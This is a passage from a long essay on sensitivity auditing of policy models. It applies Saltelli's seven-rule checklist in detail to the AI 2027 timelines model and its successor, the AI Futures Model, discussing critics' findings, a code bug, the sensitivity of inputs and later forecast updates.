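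People who did not write the checklist have adopted parts of the method. The Netherlands Environmental Assessment Agency included the NUSAP notation in its guidance on uncertainty, and researchers led by Ides Boone used it to evaluate assumptions about microbial contamination. An institution may find it easier to adopt one such procedure than to commission a complete audit.

It is harder to show that an audit changed a decision. In 2023, Saltelli and colleagues criticised an EU water plan that assumed irrigated land in Europe would cover at most 30 million hectares in 2050. When researchers varied the uncertain inputs together, they got a range of 15 to 40 million, with a few results as high as 63 million. Saltelli and colleagues recommended that the EU redraft its policies to allow for the extreme cases, but their recommendation does not show that the policies changed. The people who rejected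 the Belgian estimate of the cost of a nuclear accident came closer to influencing a decision, though they rejected only the number itself. Strong evidence of influence would include a draft decision from before the audit, the final decision, and an official explanation of why they differed.

Institutions also have reasons to avoid audits. Saltelli and colleagues cite the researcher Patrick van Zwanenberg for the concern that wider scrutiny could lead to "endless deconstruction of planned policies" and more expensive regulation. They reply that uncertainty needn't prevent a political agreement and can give negotiators more options. That is plausible when everyone wants an agreement, but not when one side benefits from delay, as the beryllium industry did.

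### Facts, values and lay reviewers

Critics of post-normal science worry that it blurs the difference between facts and values. Anne Glover's proposal to keep science separate from politics reflects a similar concern. The critics have some grounds for their worry, because Saltelli and his co-authors say in the 2023 paper that their three proposed approaches, including post-normal science, "share an opposition to neoliberal policies". Someone who supports those policies could reasonably doubt that an audit by the same group would be impartial.

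The authors reply that no method is neutral. If they are right, sensitivity auditing isn't neutral either, so auditors should disclose their own political commitments. A second auditor with different commitments could then repeat the work. Comparing the two audits would show which findings both auditors reached, though neither audit would be neutral.

An auditor can also keep facts and values apart in the report while recognising that both affect the decision. The 2023 paper discusses wind farms and other industrial projects in northern Scandinavia that disrupt reindeer migration and so harm Sámi herders. Moving some of the industry to Iceland would avoid this harm, but Iceland would need more hydroelectric and geothermal plants, which would damage the environment there. How far a wind farm diverts the reindeer is a factual question, while whether cheaper electricity justifies the harm to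 herders depends on values. Saltelli and colleagues suggest that a model could compare the options and show the uncertainty, but insist that the choice must be political.

The same case helps answer the objection that lay people can't judge technical work. The paper quotes Tyler and colleagues, who worked with herders to build a conceptual model of reindeer herding and concluded that only herders could legitimately select the factors that influence it. They found that legal frameworks and habitat loss, among other things, might matter far more than the projected effects of climate change. Scientists who modelled only temperature and snow would have missed these factors.

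Herders should not have the final word on every factor, because a biologist may know about a parasite they have not yet encountered. The objection is right about lay people checking code, since knowing about reindeer does not qualify anyone to find an error in a computer program. An audit also needs specialists for that. Lay participants can contribute most by advising on what to include, correcting local facts and judging whether the question makes sense.

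The UK's energy department already trains reviewers with a sabotaged model. Organisers could use a similar model to test whether specialists and residents notice different problems, by planting ten programming errors and leaving out ten facts that local people know. If specialists found most of the errors and residents found most of the missing facts, that would support using both groups. If residents found little that the specialists had missed, organisers would have less reason to include them for their knowledge, though they might still have a right to be heard.

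### Fairness to modellers, and to the checklist

One objection to the manifesto is that it judged epidemic modellers by standards nobody could meet in an emergency. Neil Ferguson defended the Imperial team along these lines. The UK guidance suggests a fair standard for urgent work. Analysts who lack time for every check should deal with the greatest risks first and tell the commissioner which risks remain. By this standard, it was fair to criticise the team for not varying the fatality ratio when it calculated its range of deaths, because doing so would have taken minutes. It would have been unfair to expect a citizens' jury that week, but the government could have organised one later, before it used the model again.

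A related complaint is that Saltelli and his colleagues are hostile to complex models, but some modellers share their concern about detail. In 2012, Saltelli and colleagues quoted the climate scientist Tamsin Edwards, who wrote that climate modellers must not put finer resolution and extra processes ahead of making multiple predictions. Both take computing time. If modellers halve the time step and the spacing of a three-dimensional grid, each run takes about 16 times as much computing. The computing time that once allowed 160 runs now allows 10, so the modellers get a more detailed picture but learn less about its uncertainty. Saltelli and colleagues admitted that Edwards was already sympathetic to their views, as the name of her blog, All Models Are Wrong, suggests, so her support doesn't show that most modellers agreed.

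A harder objection to answer is that the checklist's own advocates have written most of the published audits. In 2023, Saltelli and colleagues listed six publications on sensitivity auditing, and Saltelli or Lo Piano was an author of every one. New methods often begin this way, because their inventors are the first to know how to use them. But the checklist had been in print for a decade by then, and its inventors are poorly placed to judge whether it finds more problems than an experienced reviewer would without it.

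An organiser could also use the sabotaged model to test the checklist. Twenty review teams would get the same model, with ten chosen at random to use the checklist and the other ten working as they normally do. If the teams with the checklist found more of the planted flaws without raising more false alarms, that would be evidence that it helps. The planted flaws would have to include flaws of framing as well as errors in the code, and someone who didn't write the checklist should choose them.

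## Auditing the AI 2027 timelines model

The timelines model behind AI 2027 is a useful test of the checklist because a critic has already searched it for faults, and the forecasters have said which of those faults they accept. Saltelli and his colleagues have not audited the model, and reading the published documents is only part of an audit.

### The superhuman coder and the two methods

Lifland and Jurkovic (2025), in *Timelines Forecast*, estimate when the leading AI company will have a "superhuman coder" for its own use, meaning an AI system that can do any coding task the company's best engineer can, but much faster and more cheaply. The company must be able to run 30 copies for every research engineer it employs, using 5 per cent of its computing budget, with each copy working 30 times as fast as the best engineer. The system has to carry out experiments but need not choose which ones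 are worth doing.

Eli Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic published the model in April 2025, together with forecasts from FutureSearch, a group of professional forecasters. Their simpler method extends METR's trend in time horizons, using a success rate of 80 per cent. It has four main inputs:

- **The starting horizon** is 15 minutes, METR's figure for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet.
- **The doubling time** is 4.5 months, with an 80 per cent interval from 2.5 to 9 months.
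- **The threshold** is the horizon a superhuman coder needs. Jurkovic chose 1.5 months of working time and Lifland chose 10 years.
- **The shape of growth** may be steady, accelerating or slowing. In the accelerating variant, each doubling takes 10 per cent less time than the one before. Lifland gave steady and accelerating growth a probability of 45 per cent each, and Jurkovic gave them 50 and 40 per cent.

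The thresholds differ because the forecasters interpreted METR's tasks differently. Lifland thought a superhuman coder would need to complete real projects that take about six months. He raised this to ten years on METR's scale because real work gives less feedback than METR's tasks and METR did not time the best experts. Jurkovic pointed out that METR's human testers have a horizon of about 90 minutes, so an AI system might surpass people at many coding tasks long before its horizon reaches ten years.

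The method then adds about four months for making the system fast and cheap enough, and subtracts about one month because companies may have better models than they have released. Finally, it shortens the remaining time to account for AI systems speeding up AI research.

The second method, "benchmarks and gaps", starts with RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks from METR. The forecasters estimate when AI will match the best human score, then add time for each ability the benchmark doesn't test, such as working without clear feedback. Lifland put more weight on this method.

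The time-horizon method gave both Lifland and Jurkovic a median of 2027. The benchmarks-and-gaps method gave medians of 2028 for Lifland, 2027 for Jurkovic and 2032 for FutureSearch. After considering factors outside the models, they settled on 2030, 2028 and 2033 respectively.

### How long the doublings take

Lifland and Jurkovic count 2,000 hours in a working year, so the two thresholds are 250 and 20,000 hours. Going from a quarter of an hour to 250 hours is a thousandfold increase, or about 10 doublings. Reaching 20,000 hours takes about 16.3 doublings. At a steady 4.5 months per doubling, the two thresholds are about 45 and 73 months away.

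In the accelerating variant, the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the second 4.05 and the third about 3.6. The total time after n doublings is:

T = 4.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + … + 0.9ⁿ⁻¹)

Multiplying both sides by 0.9 gives the same series shifted along by one term. Subtracting that from the original cancels everything except the first term of one series and the last term of the other:

T − 0.9T = 4.5 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ)

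The left side is 0.1T, so T = 45 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ). Because 0.9ⁿ is above zero for every n, the total is always less than 45 months. As the 45th month approaches, the number of doublings grows without limit, and so does the horizon.

The table gives the waits in months for different rates of acceleration.

| Growth | To 250 hours | To 20,000 hours | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 45 | 73 | None |
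| Each doubling 5% shorter | 36 | 51 | 90 |
| Each doubling 10% shorter | 29 | 37 | 45 |
| Each doubling 15% shorter | 24 | 28 | 30 |

These figures leave out the further speed-up from AI-assisted research, which has a large effect. Lifland's median for this method was August 2027, 28 months after April 2025. Without that speed-up, reaching his threshold takes 37 months in the accelerating variant and 73 months with steady growth.

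The limit also makes the threshold seem less important than it is. Lifland's 80 per cent interval for the threshold runs from one month to 1,200 years. Moving from one end to the other lengthens the wait from 42 to 104 months with steady growth, but only from 28 to 41 months in the accelerating variant. What a superhuman coder needs to be able to do seems to matter little in that variant because of the shape of the curve, not because of any evidence about coding.

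### Two inputs that never varied

In June 2025, titotal, a pseudonymous computational physicist, examined the code as well as the write-up in *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*. One of their main complaints was that the simulations drew most inputs from wide ranges but always used 15 minutes for the starting horizon and 10 per cent for the acceleration.

Using a fixed starting horizon has little effect on the forecast. If the true figure were 7.5 minutes, the model would need one more doubling, which adds 4.5 months with steady growth. In the accelerating variant, the extra doubling adds about 1.6 months for Jurkovic's threshold and 0.8 for Lifland's. *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* says that uncertainty in the starting horizon was a plausible addition but would not have much impact, which is correct for errors of this size.

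Fixing the rate at 10 per cent is more serious, since changing it to 5 or 15 per cent moves the longer wait to 51 or 28 months. In a May 2025 update, Lifland let the rate vary and found that the median moved by only one month. But the median is a poor test of whether fixing the rate mattered, because a rate that may be higher or lower than 10 per cent lengthens some waits and shortens others. This can greatly widen the range of results while barely moving the median.

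In a small global sensitivity analysis of the accelerating variant, each of three inputs takes one of two equally likely values: 2.5 or 9 months for the doubling time, 5 or 15 per cent for the acceleration, and 250 or 20,000 hours for the threshold. The eight combinations give waits of 13 to 102 months. The doubling time accounts for 73 per cent of the variance, the acceleration for 15 per cent, the threshold for 4 per cent, and interactions for the rest. The range of 5 to 15 per cent is only an illustration, and a wider one would increase the share due to acceleration. With these values, titotal was right that the acceleration needed a range, but the doubling time, which Lifland and Jurkovic did vary, matters much more.

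### The 15-nanosecond test

A Reddit user, mambo-12345, changed the starting horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds. titotal reports that the most likely arrival date for a superhuman coder was still mid-2026, although the median moved to 2035. An AI system with a horizon of 15 nanoseconds could do nothing useful, so a forecast that it would overtake the best engineers within about a year looks absurd.

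The formula explains both results. Starting at 15 nanoseconds adds about 36 doublings. With steady growth, these take another 161 months and push the median back. In the accelerating variant, they lengthen Lifland's wait only from 37 to 45 months, because of the limit.

The forecasters answered that anyone who lowers the starting horizon should also lengthen the first doubling, which would remove the absurd result. They argued that the doubling time depends on how capable AI already is, so a doubling time of 4.5 months applies at a horizon of 15 minutes. If each doubling has always taken 10 per cent less time than the one before, the doubling that began at 15 nanoseconds would have taken about 16 years, and getting from there to 15 minutes would have taken about 159 years.

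The reply is sound, but it shows that two inputs that look independent in the parameter file are linked. Lifland made a related point in the May update, that anyone who greatly lowers the starting horizon should also lower the probability of acceleration. Users needed to know about these links before changing the numbers.

### Whether growth should accelerate at all

The nanosecond test does not show whether a 45 per cent probability of accelerating growth was justified. In April, Lifland and Jurkovic pointed to METR's finding, based on few data points, that horizons had doubled faster since 2024. They also suggested that, for people, going from one-month to two-month tasks is a smaller step than going from one-day to two-day tasks.

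titotal doubted that this was true of AI systems, which learn from large numbers of examples. There are far more tutorials for short tasks than for long ones, and an amateur might get through a week's job by following tutorials, while a year's project requires experience. The recent speed-up could also be temporary, or a change to a new steady rate.

The forecasters conceded in *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* that their reasoning had been underdeveloped, but said that they should have given acceleration more than 45 per cent. They now had two main arguments for acceleration. The first is that an AI system much better than people at tasks of every length would have an infinite time horizon, which steady doubling never reaches. The second is that long tasks depend mostly on general skills, such as planning and noticing mistakes. These skills carry over from one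 long task to another, so progress should become easier as tasks get longer.

The first argument shows that growth must accelerate at some point if such a system ever arrives, but not that acceleration starts at 15 minutes or that the rate is 10 per cent. The forecasters accept that growth might stay nearly steady until shortly before the horizon becomes infinite, though they think this less likely. The second argument is more relevant to the timing, but it rests on intuition about which skills matter.

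Lifland tested his intuition by estimating how hard different doublings would be before working out what his answers implied for the model. Comparing tasks of hours with tasks of weeks gave a rate of about 7 per cent per doubling, while comparing weeks with years gave about 30 per cent. He concluded that the model accelerated too much at short horizons relative to long ones, and he expected substantial acceleration to begin somewhere between weeks and months.

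The forecast depends heavily on when doublings start to speed up. If the doubling time stays constant until the horizon reaches a 40-hour week and each later doubling takes 10 per cent less time, the wait for Lifland's threshold is about 60 months instead of 37. Even if each later doubling takes 30 per cent less time, the wait is about 47 months. Lifland's May update allowed for a delayed start to the speed-up, which he estimated moved the time-horizon median five months later.

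### The bug in the research speed-up

The model represents AI systems' help with research as a multiplier on the speed of algorithmic progress. In Lifland's version, the multiplier starts at about 1.1, meaning progress is about 10 per cent faster than in 2024, and reaches 8.5 when the superhuman coder arrives. The model also needs values for the time in between.

Lifland meant the extra speed to grow by a constant factor, from 0.1 to 7.5. Halfway through, the extra speed would be √(0.1 × 7.5), or about 0.87, giving a multiplier of 1.87. But the code made the whole multiplier grow by a constant factor, from 1.1 to 8.5, so its halfway value was √(1.1 × 8.5), or about 3.06. Simulated research was therefore much too fast in the middle of the period, even though the values at both ends were correct.

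titotal noticed the symptom by running the calculation backwards from 2025. It gave a research speed in 2022 of about 0.6, where 1 stands for the speed in 2024. Jurkovic had estimated that AI tools made algorithmic progress only 3 to 30 per cent faster than it would have been without them, which can't account for such a large change. titotal blamed an unjustified equation, and the forecasters later realised that it was not the equation Lifland had intended.

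Correcting the bug alone moved the time-horizon median later by nine months. The forecasters admitted that they had not compared the model with past horizons before publishing it, and that they would have found the bug if they had.

Another critic, Peter Johnson, had already suggested or inspired the changes in the May update, which moved Lifland's median from August 2027 to February 2029. The largest change added 13 months by better accounting for diminishing returns, where each further advance in software tends to require more research than the last. With the bug corrected too, the median became November 2029, and the probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55 to about 30 per cent. The forecasters paid each critic $500.

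They called the change substantial but emphasised that 30 per cent is still a significant probability. Both descriptions are fair. The new median lies well inside the original 80 per cent interval of October 2025 to 2039. But a government that prepares only for events more likely than not would have acted on the original probability but not on the new one.

### Where the write-up and the code differed

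The write-up of the benchmarks and gaps model describes fitting an S-shaped curve to AI systems' scores on RE-Bench, which predicts that they will match the best human score in 2026. titotal found that the simulation instead uses dates that the forecasters chose by judgement, although a reader would naturally assume that it uses the curve's prediction. The 80 per cent intervals for these dates run from September 2025 to January 2031 for Lifland and from August 2025 to November 2026 for Jurkovic.

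titotal first accused them of leaving these dates out of the write-up, then withdrew the charge because one of its tables included them. The forecasters replied that the curve had informed their judgement, and they made this clearer. They also largely agreed that the RE-Bench step had little point, and dropped it from their next model, which AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) introduces.

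A second mismatch was between the model and a graph on the AI 2027 website that showed time horizons rising steeply towards 2027. The graph's caption said that each doubling was 15 per cent easier than the last, but the simulations used 10 per cent. Lifland confirmed to titotal that the model had not produced the curve. Scott Alexander, who wrote the AI 2027 story, and Daniel Kokotajlo had compared new AI results with the curve and said they supported the forecast, though Kokotajlo added that it was too early to be sure.

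The forecasters apologised and said they had since found a bug in the graph's code. They also argued that the mistake had worked against them. The curve was higher in 2025 than a typical path from the model, so new results would have looked more favourable next to the real forecast. This fairly answers any suspicion that they drew the curve to flatter the model, but it doesn't help readers who judged the model by how well someone else's data fitted a curve it had never produced.

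The label "exponential" could also mislead readers, because even the steady variant speeds up once AI systems start helping with research. The forecasters added a note explaining this.

### The seven rules applied

On rule 1, the model has more parameters than its data can support. titotal counts nine parameters in the time-horizon method and about five more in benchmarks and gaps, compared with 11 data points in METR's trend. titotal also fitted two accelerating curves, each with three parameters, to those points. Both fitted closely, but by 2030 one predicted an infinite time horizon and the other a horizon of a few months. The forecasters reply that they would have to guess at the extra influences anyway, and that including them as numbers is more transparent. This is a good reason to include research speed-ups, which have a large effect, but it doesn't justify fitting a curve that the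 simulation never uses.

Rule 1 also requires checking whether anyone drew conclusions that went beyond the model's purpose. Lifland and Jurkovic stated clearly what they were forecasting and put FutureSearch's later date next to their own. But *Forecasting time to automated superhuman coders* (2025), a copy of the April text without the later edits, has no prominent warning about how much of the forecast is guesswork. In December 2025 they added a warning that the forecast relies heavily on intuitive judgement.

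The model does better than many on rule 2. Its main table gives a reason for most inputs, and the forecast begins by stating its conditions, including no pandemic, no war and no deliberate slowdown. But some of the reasons were weak. In a footnote, Lifland and Jurkovic suggested that growth might be accelerating because companies now release models sooner after training them. If a company releases two models a year apart, the first seven months after training and the second only one month after, it finished training them 18 months apart, so progress was slower than the release dates suggest. titotal pointed this out, and the forecasters withdrew the argument.

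On rule 3, the forecasters kept the final range wide, with Lifland's 80 per cent interval for benchmarks and gaps running from 2025 to beyond 2050, but some ranges inside the calculation were too narrow. To fit the RE-Bench curve, they assumed that scores would level off at around 2.0, with a standard deviation of 0.25. This leaves only about a 2 per cent chance that AI systems level off below 1.5, the score they needed to match the best human. The ceilings estimated in the original RE-Bench paper average 1.67. With that mean and the same standard deviation, the chance is about 25 per cent. The simulation did not use the curve, so these assumptions affected the forecast only through the forecasters' judgement.

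Rule 4 asks modellers to find their models' weak points before publishing. The offer to pay critics was generous and led to corrections, but most of these came after AI 2027 had reached a large audience. The first version should have included an analysis like the one in the May appendix, which shows the forecast with and without acceleration and research speed-ups.

The forecasters did best on rule 5. uvafan's public repository, *AI 2027 Timelines and Takeoff Simulations*, contains the code, instructions for running both methods, and a file where users can enter their own inputs. Without the repository, mambo-12345 could not have run the nanosecond test and titotal could not have found most of the mismatches. But the write-up contained hardly any equations, so titotal had to work out the formula for accelerating growth from a verbal description and the code.

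Whether the forecasters did the right sums, as rule 6 requires, depends on what the reader needs to know. The arrival of a superhuman coder is a sensible thing to forecast for someone worried that AI research will suddenly speed up. A young programmer choosing a career needs to know when AI systems will do ordinary coding work more cheaply than people, which could happen years earlier. The forecast is also conditional on nobody slowing AI development. That suits a government deciding whether to intervene, because it shows what might happen without intervention, but someone who wants an unconditional date has to allow for the chance of a slowdown.

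On rule 7, the forecasters carried out a proper uncertainty analysis, sampling the varied inputs jointly thousands of times and allowing for correlation between the gaps. They did not publish a sensitivity analysis that ranked the inputs. The May update lists how much each revision changed the median, but it does not show which inputs cause most of the remaining uncertainty.

Differences between the forecasters suggest where some of that uncertainty comes from. In *Superhuman Coding in AI 2027*, FutureSearch endorses the benchmarks-and-gaps method and says it used it, but its median was four to five years later than Lifland's and Jurkovic's. The table gives each forecaster's median for the gaps that follow the time-horizon step, in months of progress at the 2024 rate.

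| Gap | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handling large codebases | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| Working without supplied feedback | 6 | 3 | 18.3 |
| Managing interacting projects | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2 |
| Specialised skills | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| Cost and speed | 6.9 | 6 | 13.5 |
| Anything else | 5.5 | 3 | 14.7 |
| Sum | 24.5 | 16.6 | 61.9 |

The sum of the medians is not exactly the median of the total, but FutureSearch clearly expected much larger gaps. Nobody has observed an AI system crossing all of these gaps, so the estimates are almost entirely judgement. A fourth forecaster could change the result by more than the nine-month bug did, so an auditor should ask how the forecasters were chosen and run the method with estimates from people who had no part in AI 2027.

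### Which faults needed the code

A careful reader of the April text could have found several of the faults by following the rules. Both fixed inputs are stated in the text, so a reader applying rules 2 and 7 would ask why they did not vary. The text also gives the argument about release dates and the high ceiling for RE-Bench in full. It also shows a mistake in Lifland's estimate for cost and speed, where he treated the two together when he should have considered speed and the number of copies. In the December edits, he said that correct reasoning would have given 0.7 or 1.9 years, depending on the data, compared with his published median of 6.9 months.

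The problem with diminishing returns was harder to find because the model left them out. An assumption hunt might have exposed the omission if a participant had known how research productivity usually behaves. Correcting it had a larger effect than any other change in the May update, which is a good reason to invite an economist.

The reader needed the code to confirm that the RE-Bench curve did not feed into the simulation. The differing dates in the write-up were a clue, but a reader might have taken them for adjustments to the curve. Anyone who compared the graph's caption with the write-up could see that the caption gave 15 per cent and the write-up 10 per cent. The graph also applied the 15 per cent to the logarithm of the horizon, and a reader could find this second error only in the graph's code.

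The research speed-up bug is the most awkward case for the checklist, because none of the seven rules covers checking a program for errors or running a forecast backwards. Comparing the code with the write-up might not have helped either. In the April text, the rate of progress rises exponentially from its starting value to its final value, which is roughly what the faulty code did. The mistake was that the code didn't do what Lifland had in mind. titotal found the symptom by comparing the model's implications for 2022 with the forecasters' own beliefs about that year.

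Faults are also easy to match to rules once critics have found them. titotal did not use the checklist, and an auditor who used it in April 2025 might have spent the available time on the wrong inputs. An audit of a forecast like this one would be more reliable if the auditor also ran the model over past years, compared the results with the record, and asked the modellers to calculate a few intermediate values by hand before they saw the program's output. In the last check, Lifland would have expected a multiplier of 1.87 at the halfway point, but the program would have shown 3.06.

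## What changed in the AI Futures Model, and what an audit would still ask

In December 2025, the AI Futures Project, the organisation behind AI 2027, replaced its April timelines model with a larger one called the AI Futures Model. The new model corrects several of the faults that critics had found. It also covers AI progress beyond the automation of coding, up to superintelligence, meaning AI much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks.

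### Three stages

The first stage ends with an "automated coder", an AI system that could replace a leading AI company's entire coding staff. This is an easier target than AI 2027's superhuman coder, which had to work 30 times as fast as the best engineer. The AI Futures Project starts from METR's trend in time horizons and guesses what horizon an automated coder would need. It then adjusts the trend because growth in computing power and staff may slow, AI systems may speed up research, and each doubling of the horizon may be easier than the last.

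The model measures progress in effective compute, the computing power used to train a system multiplied by the efficiency of the software. If a company uses four times as much computing power and its software becomes three times as efficient, effective compute rises twelvefold. A team member explained in the comments under *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), a forum copy of the announcement, that the model uses the time horizon only to estimate how much effective compute an automated coder requires.

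In the second stage, AI systems improve at "research taste", the skill of choosing experiments and learning from them, until they match the company's best researcher. How long this takes depends on how good their taste is when coding becomes automatic, how quickly it improves, and how much a shortage of computing power for experiments slows the work.

In the third stage, AI systems do all the research, including research on improving themselves. Better taste speeds up research, but good ideas also become harder to find. With Lifland's median inputs, and if only taste improves, each doubling of research speed takes 20 per cent longer than the one before. If the first doubling takes a year, the second takes 1.2 years and the third 1.44, so the feedback from better taste weakens. In 38 per cent of the simulations, the doublings get shorter instead.

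### Data, guesses and sliders

The AI Futures Project says only some of its model's inputs are grounded in data and the rest are "intuitive guesses". The time-horizon trend comes from METR's tests. The estimate of how quickly research taste will improve draws on how fast AI systems have moved through the human range on other measures.

The forecasters chose by judgement the time horizon that an automated coder needs. Daniel Kokotajlo chose three years of working time, and Eli Lifland chose about 125 years. Another input is how fast research would go if a company had unlimited coding labour but no extra computing power. The 90 per cent interval runs from 2 to 201 times the present speed, according to a reader's summary in the comments.

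People who disagree with these guesses can change them on the model's website. The site has five main sliders for the inputs that affect the results most, and checkboxes that turn off some features of the model. A user who doubts that the growth in time horizons will accelerate can choose steady or slowing growth.

### Why the date moved by three to five years

To compare the old and new models, the AI Futures Project set every input to Lifland's median value and calculated when a superhuman coder would arrive. The old time-horizon method gave January 2027 with accelerating growth and September 2028 with steady growth. The new model gave December 2031, about 5 years later than the first date and 3.25 years later than the second. The project divided the five-year difference roughly as follows.

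| Change in the model | Delay |
|---|---|
| New input estimates, mostly about time horizons | 1 year |
| Less help from AI systems before coding is fully automated | 2 years |
| Slower growth in computing power and staff | 1 year |
| Experiments need computing power as well as labour | 1 year |

The two-year item includes the correction for diminishing returns and the bug in the research speed-up, both described above. The last item is new. If programmers write experiments ten times faster but the company has no more computers to run them on, research doesn't go ten times faster.

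Only about 0.6 years of the five-year shift came from METR's horizons growing more slowly than the forecasters had expected. Most of it came from the forecasters changing their minds about how research works. The project acknowledges that improvements to the model changed its views more than new evidence did.

### The 2026 updates

After progress in early 2026, the forecasters reversed direction and shortened their timelines. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), published in April, Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. They had switched to METR's revised time horizons and added results for three new models. Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 to 4 months, and Lifland shortened his to 4.5. Kokotajlo also lowered his estimate of the time horizon an automated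 coder needs, from three years to one, because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

The update doesn't say how much each change contributed, but a simplified calculation gives a rough idea. Assuming that the horizon starts at one hour and doubles at a constant rate, and that a working year has 2,000 hours, reaching three years takes about 12.6 doublings, or 69 months at the old doubling time. Changing the doubling time alone to four months shortens the wait by 19 months, changing the requirement alone to one year shortens it by 9 months, and making both changes shortens it by 25 months.

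An auditor would ask whether Claude Opus 4.6 was counted twice as evidence, since its measured horizon supported the shorter doubling time and its impressiveness supported the lower horizon requirement. Counting it twice may be justified, because if a system is more useful than expected for its horizon, a lower horizon may be enough to replace programmers. But Kokotajlo gives his reason in a single clause, and a change that can move the forecast by six to nine months deserves an explanation of what the system did and why that affects the requirement.

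In its most recent update, from August 2026, the AI Futures Project reported that its forecasts had moved slightly earlier. It also added two ways of estimating when an automated coder will arrive. One extrapolates the revenue of the leading AI company. The other, which the forecasters prefer, uses coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up the work of software engineers at AI companies.

The simplest version of the uplift method assumes that the extra speed, which is the uplift minus one, doubles at regular intervals. Kokotajlo's median estimates are an uplift of 2 today, a doubling time of five months, and an uplift of 20 when the automated coder arrives. The extra speed must therefore grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. The table shows the effect of replacing one estimate with another figure from the update.

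| Changed estimate | Months to an automated coder |
|---|---|
| None | 21 |
| Uplift today is 1.04 | 44 |
| Uplift today is 4 | 13 |
| Doubling time is 3.5 months | 15 |
| Automated coder needs an uplift of 32 | 25 |

Changing one input at a time is adequate for such a short formula. The largest uncertainty is how much AI helps programmers now. The uplift of 1.04 was the low end of METR's results from a study of programmers, and METR thought the study underestimated the effect because people who expected AI to help were less likely to take part. The figure of 4 came from an internal Anthropic survey in April 2026, and the forecasters think employees probably overestimate the benefit. Better measurements of current uplift would improve this forecast more than further debate about the requirement.

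The forecasters estimated the doubling time partly from reported uplift at Anthropic, which rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. But the earlier figure is the median of a group selected for heavy use of the company's coding tool, and the later one is a geometric mean. An auditor would want the same statistic for comparable groups before treating the difference as growth.

All three methods gave similar dates, which made Kokotajlo somewhat more confident. He had estimated the inputs without calculating the results, so the agreement is some evidence that his views are consistent. It is weaker evidence that they are right, because he chose the inputs for each method and the methods share the rest of the model. The project also discloses that Lifland saw the simple uplift model's results before setting his uplift inputs, and that the forecasters may have been unconsciously biased towards confirming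 their existing views.

### Assumptions and size

The first of the manifesto's five principles, "mind the assumptions", is to check whether the assumptions hold and how much the answer depends on them. The model's website explains the inputs and lets readers change them, but a commenter on the announcement complained that they couldn't find the equations in one block or an index of the variables. Without these, even a reader who understands each of the 33 inputs may not be able to tell how they work together.

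The team has published what one member called a "basic sensitivity analysis". The December announcement also describes Monte Carlo simulations, which provide an uncertainty analysis. Neither the announcement nor the April and August updates show how much of the spread in the results comes from each input and from interactions between inputs, as a global sensitivity analysis should.

Kokotajlo's notes in the December announcement show why interactions between inputs need attention. His inputs gave 2029 for the automated coder with accelerating horizon growth and 2034 with steady growth. When he kept growth steady but shortened the doubling time to about four months, the date was 2030. The notes omit the fourth combination, accelerating growth with a four-month doubling time, so a reader can't tell how much the effect of acceleration depends on the doubling time.

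Another influential assumption, which is harder to notice, is the ceiling on the S-shaped curve that the model uses for the share of coding tasks AI can do. By default, the ceiling is 105 per cent. The forecasters set it above 100 because a ceiling of exactly 100 would mean that people always remained better at some tasks. How far above 100 they set it could also affect the forecast date. A standard S-curve (a logistic function) crosses 100 per cent about 3.0 units after its midpoint if the ceiling is 105 per cent, but about 4.6 units after if the ceiling is 101 per cent. The effect on the date would be smaller if the forecasters then refitted the curve to present-day uplift, so an auditor should rerun the whole model with several ceilings.

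"Mind the hubris", the second principle, asks whether extra detail reduces the error or adds to it. Thomas Kwa provided a partial test in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026). His model has eight parameters and took about 15 hours to build and write up. Its main equation is:

S′ = (L / (1 − f))^α × C^ζ × S^(1 − β)

S is the efficiency of AI software and S′ is the speed at which it rises. L is the amount of human labour, C is computing power, and f is the share of research tasks that AI has automated. People work only on the remaining tasks, so when AI has automated half of all research tasks, each remaining task gets twice as much human labour, and when it has automated 99 per cent, each gets 100 times as much. The exponents α and ζ determine how much labour and computing power contribute. The last exponent contains β, which describes how much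 harder further improvements become. If β were zero, a constant research effort would produce the same percentage improvement every year, which the April 2025 model implicitly assumed.

Kwa's median date for automating more than 99 per cent of AI research and development is late 2032. He concluded that the larger model's findings are "fairly robust to simplifications". The agreement is some evidence for those findings, because his model left out research taste, time horizons and accelerating growth. But he took his input values from other timelines models and from asking around, so both models could share mistakes.

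Kwa also explained leaving out time horizons by noting that, in the AI Futures Model, the input that controls whether they accelerate can move the forecast arrival of the automated coder from 2028 to 2049. Replacing that input with a direct estimate of software progress makes the forecast less sensitive, but partly by assuming no acceleration. As with the evapotranspiration equations, leaving out an alternative doesn't show that it is wrong.

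His sensitivity analysis is a useful example for the larger project. He varied each parameter while drawing the others at random, and plotted the median date. This is close to the calculation behind the first-order index, although it doesn't measure interactions between parameters. The median date depended most on β and on how quickly better software leads to more automation.

Kwa goes too far when he suggests that any reasonable model will predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress stalls or someone deliberately slows it. Those two exceptions cover most of the reasons the forecast might be wrong, so someone who thinks progress is likely to stall has little reason to be reassured by the claim.

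### Who chose the question

The third principle, "mind the framing", concerns the values and interests behind a model. The AI Futures Project chose its own milestones, and its updates mention no outside group that helped select them. But outsiders have influenced the method. In the comments on the December announcement, a reader objected to the heavy reliance on time horizons, and a team member replied that he also wanted other methods but hadn't had time to add them before the launch. The project added two in August.

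According to the project's description of its team, it accepts donations, and its executive director, Kokotajlo, oversees both research and policy recommendations. An early date could make those recommendations seem more urgent. This is a reason to let people who disagree with the recommendations propose inputs and milestones, though, as with the companies' estimates, it doesn't show that the date is wrong.

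A labour ministry, for instance, might ask when AI will be able to do most office jobs. The milestone closest to this in the model is an AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, which the project defines more precisely as one that could automate 95 per cent of remote jobs in the United States. But the model mainly simulates AI research, and the project describes its translation into general abilities as "very rough", so the ministry would be relying on one of the weakest parts of the model.

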